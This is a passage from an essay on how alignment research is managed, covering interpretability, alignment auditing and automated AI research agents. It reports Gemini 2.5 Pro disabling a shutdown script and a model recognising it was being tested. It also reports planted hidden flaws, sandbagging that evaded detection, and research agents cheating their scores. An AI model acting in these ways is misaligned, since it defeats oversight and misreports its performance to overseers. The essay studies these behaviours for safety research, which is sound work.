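Resolution's founders have also changed their minds somewhat about how to organize the work. In 2025 the Alignment Team argued that most of its open problems were modular, so people could solve them separately. The founders now want many of the researchers in one place. They point out that if separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, there will be very few exchanges. The two views are partly compatible. An outsider can solve a well-stated problem, but choosing the next problem takes people who understand several areas and talk often, as researchers did at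 Bell Labs.

Irving has said that his researchers would succeed if they identified an obstacle, then showed in a simplified setting that one training method fails on it and another works. AI companies could then try the better method on their own systems. This criterion is usable for a single project, though someone still has to judge whether the simplified setting resembles a real superhuman AI.

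### Wentworth's charge

In December 2024 John Wentworth wrote a post-mortem of the alignment field. He compared its researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his view, most of them choose problems where they can make visible progress. That progress attracts funders and newcomers, and even if everyone is hardworking and honest, the field fills up with work that does little about the hardest parts of alignment.

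UK AISI's complaint about appealing and tractable problems is a milder version of the same charge. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives it some support, estimating that more than 500 people work, in some sense, on adjusting how models behave through training. Much of that work assumes that progress will be smooth and that models will not easily learn to deceive. But AI companies need this work for their products and would pay for it anyway, so the number does not show that these people would otherwise have worked on harder problems. The reviewers also say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they will have missed some of the work that Wentworth wants.

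Critics replied that many fields advance through small, solvable problems. In AI, for example, one team improves the training data, another the network design and another the chips, and the gains mostly add up even though no team has a theory of the whole. Medicine and computer chess have often progressed the same way.

Wentworth answered that in such fields somebody had already solved the central problem, and only smaller ones were left. This is close to Kuhn's view that normal science starts after a community has accepted a model solution. Wentworth's critics pointed out that many AI researchers did not notice when deep learning solved their field's central problem. If so, alignment researchers may also be unable to tell whether their own central problem has been solved, and it can be reasonable to bet on existing methods without proof that they are enough.

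A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion said that the hard part of designing a new kind of surgical robot is usually working out what it must do, and that excellent components cannot make up for the wrong requirements. In an established product, the requirements are well known and progress comes from many small improvements. Alignment looks more like the new robot, since researchers still disagree about what they would have to show before calling a superhuman system safe.

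Much of the dispute is about whether AI systems can take over alignment research before anyone solves the hardest problems. If careful use of current methods can make these systems trustworthy enough, people may need only small improvements for now. Wentworth expects such systems to produce research that looks right to reviewers but fails on more powerful AI, and he thinks spotting the flaws requires the same understanding people had hoped to delegate. His critics think people could judge an AI's honesty and good sense from its other work, much as they do with a colleague. Their argument is plausible for ordinary mistakes but weaker for a model that behaves well because it detects that people are judging it.

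Automation could also change which problems look easy. AI models can now settle open questions in mathematics, so theorists can get quick answers to questions they can state precisely. Resolution's founders see this as a reason to invest in theory, because a proof filters out false progress. They also warn that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A group could prove hundreds of theorems about honesty that don't help because its definition of honesty is wrong.

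A manager can partly answer Wentworth's charge with a safety argument, because a small problem is worth solving if the argument fails without a solution to it. But researchers still choose which gaps in the argument to seek funding for, and assessors who score feasibility will tend to prefer the easier ones. A funder could publish the argument each year with the amount spent on each gap, to show which gaps nobody was working on.

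## Interpretability teams: changing course when the main method disappoints

Interpretability researchers can test ideas on real AI models every day, which theorists usually cannot, but they have never agreed on what makes a good explanation of a network. From 2023 many of them worked on one method, the sparse autoencoder, and improved its scores without knowing whether better scores made it more useful. In early 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tried the method on a practical task, found that it did badly, and put less effort into developing it.

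### What a sparse autoencoder does

A neural network contains many simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation, for every input. Anthropic (2023) argued that trying to understand a network by finding out what activates each neuron does not work well, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts on the same neurons.

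Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Cats raise the first neuron's activation, cars raise the second's, and boats lower both. Each neuron responds to two concepts, but three "features", one per concept, would describe the activity clearly. For example, when both activations are −1, the boat feature is 1 and the other two are 0.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to make this kind of translation. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, then tries to rebuild x from them:

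x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and the number of features in use, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. Some of DeepMind's autoencoders had about 131,000 features. Researchers find out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

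Teams invested in the method because a readable version of any activation would have made most other interpretability work easier. But nobody had a list of a network's true concepts to compare the features with, so teams measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team says it spent much of 2024 on this research and learned little from that measure. A perfect score would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a small improvement in an imperfect score meant.

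*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later showed how misleading the measure can be by testing four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

Teams also used AI models to score how readable the features were. One model describes a feature from examples, then a model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. DeepMind's researchers noticed that averaging these scores over all features can mislead. An autoencoder could get an excellent average by devoting most of its features to specific pairs of words, even if it left everything else to a few features that nobody can read. The word-pair features would raise the average because they are easy to describe, though they are rarely active.

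A manager in 2023 had good reason to back the method, because the evidence then suggested that studying single neurons would not work. The mistake was waiting a year or more to ask what the features could do that simpler tools could not.

### The harmful-prompt test

The DeepMind team reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. It wanted a task with a measurable result that people outside interpretability cared about, and where autoencoders seemed likely to have an advantage. It chose detecting prompts from users who intend harm, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025.

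Disguised prompts made detection difficult. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as one that quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

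The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Because a probe can use every activation, the team expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They thought a detector limited to a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The opposite happened. The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

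The team also trained a probe on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some of the information needed for detection.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An early version of the test turned up a feature that separated the harmful and harmless collections very well, but it seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison. The correction also helped the probe, so the results slightly understate what the autoencoder contributed.

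A single failure could have meant only that the team had picked the wrong task. Afterwards, the researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won, because "harmful intent" might involve too many concepts for a few features to capture. Ideally, they would have worked this out beforehand.

The DeepMind team called its results disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. It gave more weight to similar results from other groups. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that autoencoder features rarely beat simpler detectors across a wide variety of datasets. Other researchers had poor results when they used autoencoders to make a model forget something or to steer its behaviour. An Anthropic study did find that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse. But the DeepMind team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward,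 it should not have been so hard to find convincing successes.

The work on simpler detectors also suggests why the early results had looked better. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the other methods. A manager who hears that a new method has succeeded should therefore ask who tried to match the result with an old method, and how hard they tried.

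DeepMind's team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It said it might return to that research if someone found an important and tractable direction or made real progress on the method's main flaws. This was a sensible way to stop because the team only had to judge that its time would probably be more useful elsewhere.

### Starting from a goal and setting a time limit

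In December 2025 the same team published the policy it now follows. The researchers start a project by explaining how the work could help advanced AI turn out well. They use that explanation to choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They usually cannot study future models directly, so they pick a proxy task on a current one. They then ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal, and look for another task if it would not.

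Nanda and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which a simple method did at least as well as autoencoders, which many people had spent years developing. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

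Under the policy, researchers therefore try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. DeepMind's team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers said in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without using any interpretability tools.

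The policy sets a time limit for projects that start from curiosity. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days, the researchers ask what the main idea is and whether they have drifted into unproductive detail. When the time is up, they look for a task that can confirm what they think they have found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they find none, they may set one more time limit, but should stop after that.

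Researchers can choose the task that will confirm an idea after they have the idea, which makes the result weaker evidence. A team that has explored a model for two weeks can usually find some test that its favourite idea will pass. A manager could ask the team to predict something about a model or dataset it has not yet looked at.

Success on a task can diverge from the goal even when the task is chosen in advance. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review of the policy, calls this the main risk in the framework. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They want researchers to keep looking for ways their task could mislead them. Where the best available task is very poor, they would usually wait for more capable models, which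 leaves a gap for groups such as ARC to fill.

Lindsey's team instead follows its curiosity until it understands something, and uses objective tests as a final check. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. They eventually found a pattern of activations that seemed to represent that character, then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's two-week limit could easily have ended this project before the researchers found anything.

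Nanda and colleagues accept that Lindsey's team is an exception. They say it has excellent research taste and is often among the first to examine a new model, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Most teams have neither advantage. A two-week limit on exploration seems about right for a junior researcher whose experiments take hours, and a manager can relax it for someone who has already found important things by exploring.

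### The case for understanding the whole network

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once hoped to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin says Nanda now considers that ambition "probably dead". The team still allows for such work as one bet among several, but wants people to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.

Critics think this would rule out the most valuable discoveries. One argued in the online discussion of the policy that nobody can say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. The critic's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another critic, yogesh, thinks that a team has to choose between understanding the machine and improving the metric (*The Pragmatic Interpretability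 Trap*).

There is also a more specific argument for full understanding, which is that a complete account of a network could reveal problems nobody was looking for, and might even show that a particular problem was absent. A proxy task shows only whether a method can find a problem someone has already thought of.

Nanda and colleagues reply that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with feedback moves faster. This is often true, but the steps may not look useful to outsiders, as with the surface studies that led to the transistor. Interpretability researchers also have no theory as trusted as the one that guided Kelly's physicists, which makes it harder to justify their patience and to know when to give up.

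Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much of the early interpretability work on neurons, has argued that striking qualitative structure can be stronger evidence than a weak metric. The first people to see cells through a microscope knew they had found something without needing a score. If hundreds of features each respond to a recognisable idea, and related ideas turn up together, chance is unlikely to be the explanation. Even when it reported its negative results, DeepMind's team agreed that autoencoder features had far more structure than chance would produce.

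One of the team's own projects supports Olah's view. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to be active when a model could recall facts about a person or thing. When they changed the activity of these features, the model invented answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or declined simple questions it could have answered. A score for how accurately a method rebuilds activations would not have led them to this discovery.

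People can recognise real structure and still misunderstand it. In 2019 Olah and Nick Cammarata found a group of connected neurons in Inception v1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took it as an example of superposition, and it helped persuade many researchers that neurons were unreadable, but Cammarata now says they misread it.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

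In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He concluded that the difficulty had come from flaws in the old design and weak tools for studying it, rather than from superposition.

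Cammarata sees something similar in language models. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He warns that this estimate depends on where one sets the thresholds, including how many weak activations to count. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself".

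Others had reconsidered neurons before him. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons needed no more active units than autoencoder features did. Cammarata's colleagues followed in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in part of a model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, an AI judge could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, and the researchers accept that some neurons do several unrelated jobs.

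Anthropic published related work the same month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it added "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

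These results support Cammarata but measure something different. A neuron that adds a chess term in one text and a chemistry term in another never adds both at once, so it could pass Shone and Dunlap's test, but it would still have two jobs by Cammarata's count. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another.

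Sceptics think the claims in Cammarata's essay go much too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His figure can be reconciled with a much higher one for single neurons, because knowing what each neuron does is very different from knowing how they work together. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, the chance that they understand all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

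Larger models also use more neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons a model needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the share it needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Someone trying to follow the whole computation would therefore have far more neurons to examine in the largest model.

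Shone and Dunlap also tried a practical task close to DeepMind's. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also done better in DeepMind's test. Neurons could still be useful when a team has no examples of what it is looking for, because they come with the network and need no further training or labels.

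During this dispute, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) announced the change on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their written reasoning might miss problems. Anthropic also needed investigators to find out why its models had misbehaved in real incidents. As with ARIA's changes to Safeguarded AI, the reasons had more to do with the speed of AI progress than with a failed test.

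Some managers already have to make decisions about the disputed work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

In March 2025, a manager had enough evidence to move people off autoencoders, but not enough to conclude that nobody would ever read a network in detail. By December 2026, there is a good case for giving a few researchers some months to compare neurons, autoencoder features and linear probes on the same tasks, since neurons take so little work to try. The 90% figure depends too much on its definitions to justify moving a whole team back to the goal of full understanding. It does justify checking the old assumption that neurons are unreadable, because many teams built their plans on it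 and Cammarata says the circuit he and Olah found was the only one of its kind he ever saw.

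## Alignment auditing at Anthropic: an attempt to build a measure of progress

The teams that worked on autoencoders spent a year or more improving a score before they learned how little it meant. Researchers who do alignment audits, which are investigations of an AI model for hidden goals or concerning behaviour, may be closer to having a useful score. Sam Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, described it in August 2025 in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He started from the problem that in alignment research "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working" (Marks, 2025). People who design neural networks, by contrast, compare designs by how well the trained models predict text. None of them thinks this measure is perfect, but they agree that improving it is probably progress.

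Marks lists several problems with having nothing similar. Alignment researchers struggle to explain their work to newcomers, and junior people who join anyway are unsure what to do. Nobody can measure whether research on debate or interpretability is succeeding, so people argue about it instead. A small group of senior researchers ends up directing the field based on their opinions. They can advise only so many projects, and since they disagree with each other, some of them must be wrong. Researchers also get little feedback on a project until they publish it and see how people receive the paper.

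### Scoring a tool by how much it helps an auditor

The proposed measure is based on the "auditing game". One team trains a model organism, an AI model with a known flaw, and teaches it not to admit the flaw. Auditors then investigate the model without being told what the flaw is, and say what they think is wrong with it. Because the first team planted the flaw, it can check whether the auditors are right.

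If the auditors are AI agents, researchers can run the same game hundreds of times, with and without a tool. Suppose an agent that can only chat with the model finds the flaw in 30 runs out of 100, and an agent that also has a new tool finds it in 45. The tool has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Marks thinks the job of an auditing researcher is to build tools that raise this rate on a standard set of flawed models.

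This kind of audit resembles the common task method from speech recognition, but it scores the investigators rather than the model, so a model that hides its flaw lowers the score instead of raising it.

Marks applies the idea to "model diffing", the search for differences between two models, such as the same model before and after training. Researchers usually test a diffing technique by checking whether its results on a few models look right. Marks suggests giving the technique to an auditing agent instead and measuring whether the agent gets better at discovering, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned. A junior researcher could run that test many times during a project, without waiting for a senior colleague's opinion.

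He said the measure had "the right shape", but that researchers would need many more test models before they could rely on it, and would have to keep updating the models as AI changed.

### The first game, played by people and then by agents

Anthropic's first target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to do whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that scores a model's answers during training, in place of a person. The aim led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and some appeared without any direct training. Auditors had to find the single aim behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams did.

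Four teams are too few to show which tools helped. People also differ in skill, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing the people with AI agents. An "investigator" agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often lost because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Because organizing the agents differently can change the win rate this much, a comparison between two tools is fair only if everything else about the agents stays the same.

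Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to find them.

Anthropic varied the investigator's tools and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But a real flaw may not come from any particular training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested a new interpretability method with auditors who had no access to the training data. The method trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Auditors with this method won 12–15% of games, compared with less than 3% for auditors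 with other interpretability tools. Managers of autoencoder research lacked this sort of evidence in 2024, because it shows whether a method helps someone find a flaw as well as how accurately it rebuilds activations. Still, auditors with the new method failed at least 85% of the time, and Anthropic itself calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

### AuditBench

A benchmark needed more than one target model. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56, built from 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters users, another subtly promotes Russia's geopolitical interests, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour once with conversations that demonstrated it and once with documents that described it. For each version, they used two methods of training the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

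The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model for a fixed time and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another AI model judges any of them correct. This scoring is generous because in a real audit somebody would have to check the wrong guesses too. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the process 16 times for each model and set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its fault. Tools that look inside the model did less well. Autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and a technique meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they did not have.

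Several tools had looked better when the researchers tested them without the agent. In one case, autoencoder features pointed clearly to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never discovered the faked solutions. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. A manager who had tested only whether each tool produced relevant evidence would have missed both problems. But a better agent might use the same tools more effectively, so a low score is not a good reason to abandon a method permanently.

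The results also depended heavily on how the researchers made the target model. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type is most like a future model with a flaw that arose on its own, so a manager should look at the results for each type before trusting the average.

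Other researchers soon began using the benchmark. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it learned from fine-tuning. An agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for their own best tool, so the real lead could be one point or six. Speech researchers avoided this doubt by having NIST score everyone's systems. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of hidden biases in language models, used the AuditBench agent as a ready-made test and counted only reports that named the exact preference, such as a fondness for owls.

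### What the games cost, and what they leave out

In the online discussion of his proposal, Marks estimated that the first target model took 8 to 12 person-months to build. About 30% of that went into developing and testing a training technique. He guessed that a similar model would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months, which is still a lot of work for a single test case. AuditBench's automated methods produced many more models, but each has a simpler flaw than the first model did.

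In 2025 Anthropic had only one model for open-ended audits, so it used the same one to tune its agents and to test them. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* calls this "a massive no-no" in an appendix. It is a particular problem in auditing because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, not checking it. A researcher who knows the answer can accidentally write instructions that nudge the agent towards it. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced the problem by tuning their tools on only 12 of their 56 models.

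A harder problem is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Marks worries that researchers could develop techniques that work only on model organisms. He suggests also testing agents on released models whose flaws users have already found, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. Those flaws were not planted, though users may not have found all of them.

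The work on introspection adapters gives some support to this worry. Researchers usually train the adapter using variants of a clean model, then apply it to a copy of that model with a new flaw. For two flaws tested this way, models described the flaw 22% and 26% of the time. When the original model already had the flaw, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A company auditing its own new model may well have no clean version to start from.

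Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion, was mainly concerned that current models are bad at keeping secrets. Auditors can catch them by asking enough questions, but he does not expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. In a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute, models hid their abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues later got a weak signal from the same models. With the add-on, the models described some kind of sandbagging in 33% of responses, though never the behaviour they actually had, compared with 15.8% for models that were not sandbagging.

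Fabien Roger thought that building good target models was the important part, and that small changes in an average mattered little. He expected most tools either to fail on a given model or to make the answer obvious. AuditBench partly supports him. Some models praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, and an agent that could only chat with them rarely noticed. With a tool that made these models write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A manager who saw only the tool's average would not know how well it found this flaw.

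### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the biggest advances in science change the concepts people use, so nobody can choose in advance a number that will measure them. He thinks that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have missed most of the discoveries that followed, because they could not have known which number mattered. He considers a bad metric worse than none because it misleads people.

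Ngo also thought that much of what Marks complained about was healthy. In his view, junior researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing. Great scientists can judge the quality of their own research, and he thought anyone who can't should learn to do that first, because it is the core of the job. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and feared that with a standard benchmark they would learn to optimize somebody else's proxy.

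Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said he sometimes told other researchers that they were pulling the field in the wrong direction. But he was defending one specific metric and had not asked people to invent metrics in general. He had reached this one after a lot of thought and several technical advances, and he wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to prove an insight, as physicists did in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

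Ngo argued mostly in general terms, and Marks was right to ask for specifics. Another commenter gave a more specific objection. Even if auditors found every planted flaw, this person would hesitate to call a new model aligned after it passed the same audit, because an AI working against its investigators would exploit whatever they had failed to look for. This is a strong objection to treating a good auditing score as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using the score to choose between two tools, which is all that Marks's proposal requires.

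The results of 2026 give each side some support. AuditBench showed that tools which produce good evidence often fail to help an agent, which researchers might not have learned by judgment alone. But the best tool gained most of its lead on models trained with documents, so a team that tried to raise the overall average could easily become good at catching one artificial kind of flaw. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone understands misalignment well enough to choose a good metric. A manager could reasonably use the score to judge people who build auditing tools, while leaving other researchers free to work out which flaws to look for.

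### AI agents that do research against a score

When a computer can calculate the score, a manager can also hand the research itself to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI whose work people cannot fully check.

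The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak model's answers, it has gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

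Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They shared their findings on a forum, and each began with a different, vague suggestion about where to look. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, but having to follow a fixed sequence of steps also held them back. Managers at Bell Labs had similarly given researchers a broad area and let them find the problem.

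The comparison flatters the agents somewhat. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak one.
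- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Some agents retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Some changed a single answer, checked whether the score went up, and so worked out the correct label.

The researchers disqualified the maths and coding shortcuts they caught, then tried two of the agents' best ideas on new kinds of task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best idea, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the team applied one of the leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one idea, in a fairly simple way, so this is weak evidence that the agents' methods cannot transfer. But the result does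 show that a score of 0.97 on a small model is a poor predictor of how useful a method will be in practice.

The next experiment had much better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each failure, agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing just one. They kept another benchmark hidden. Agents also had to write a short paper about each method before seeing its result, which stopped them from inventing a justification afterwards.

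On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest.

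A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. The true number of cheating methods could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and might share their blind spots.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimized against that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic also notes that such audits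 are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

### What the manager still has to judge

With a reliable score, a manager does not need to know which method will work. Ouchi and Maguire call this output control, and it makes research cheap to delegate. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher. Deciding when to stop was also easy, because each agent worked until its score levelled off or 48 hours had passed. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

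But people had chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, and had inspected examples by hand before accepting each benchmark. They also decided how much harm to a model's other abilities they would accept. Every reported method passed a check for significant damage to those abilities, yet all ten made the model worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points with confidence. A manager who read only that the methods had passed would not know about this decline, which might annoy the models' users.

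Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations. This seems right for what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work. This shift also makes the dispute between Marks and Ngo more urgent. If a company sets agents to work on raising auditing scores, they will probably find any difference between planted and natural flaws much faster than people would, and may exploit it without anyone noticing. Before delegating such work, a manager should have some test models that neither the agents nor the people instructing them have seen.

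### Tests for releasing a model

AI companies also use alignment scores to decide whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured how well it stayed within the scope of what users had authorized, and the other measured how well it reported what it had done.

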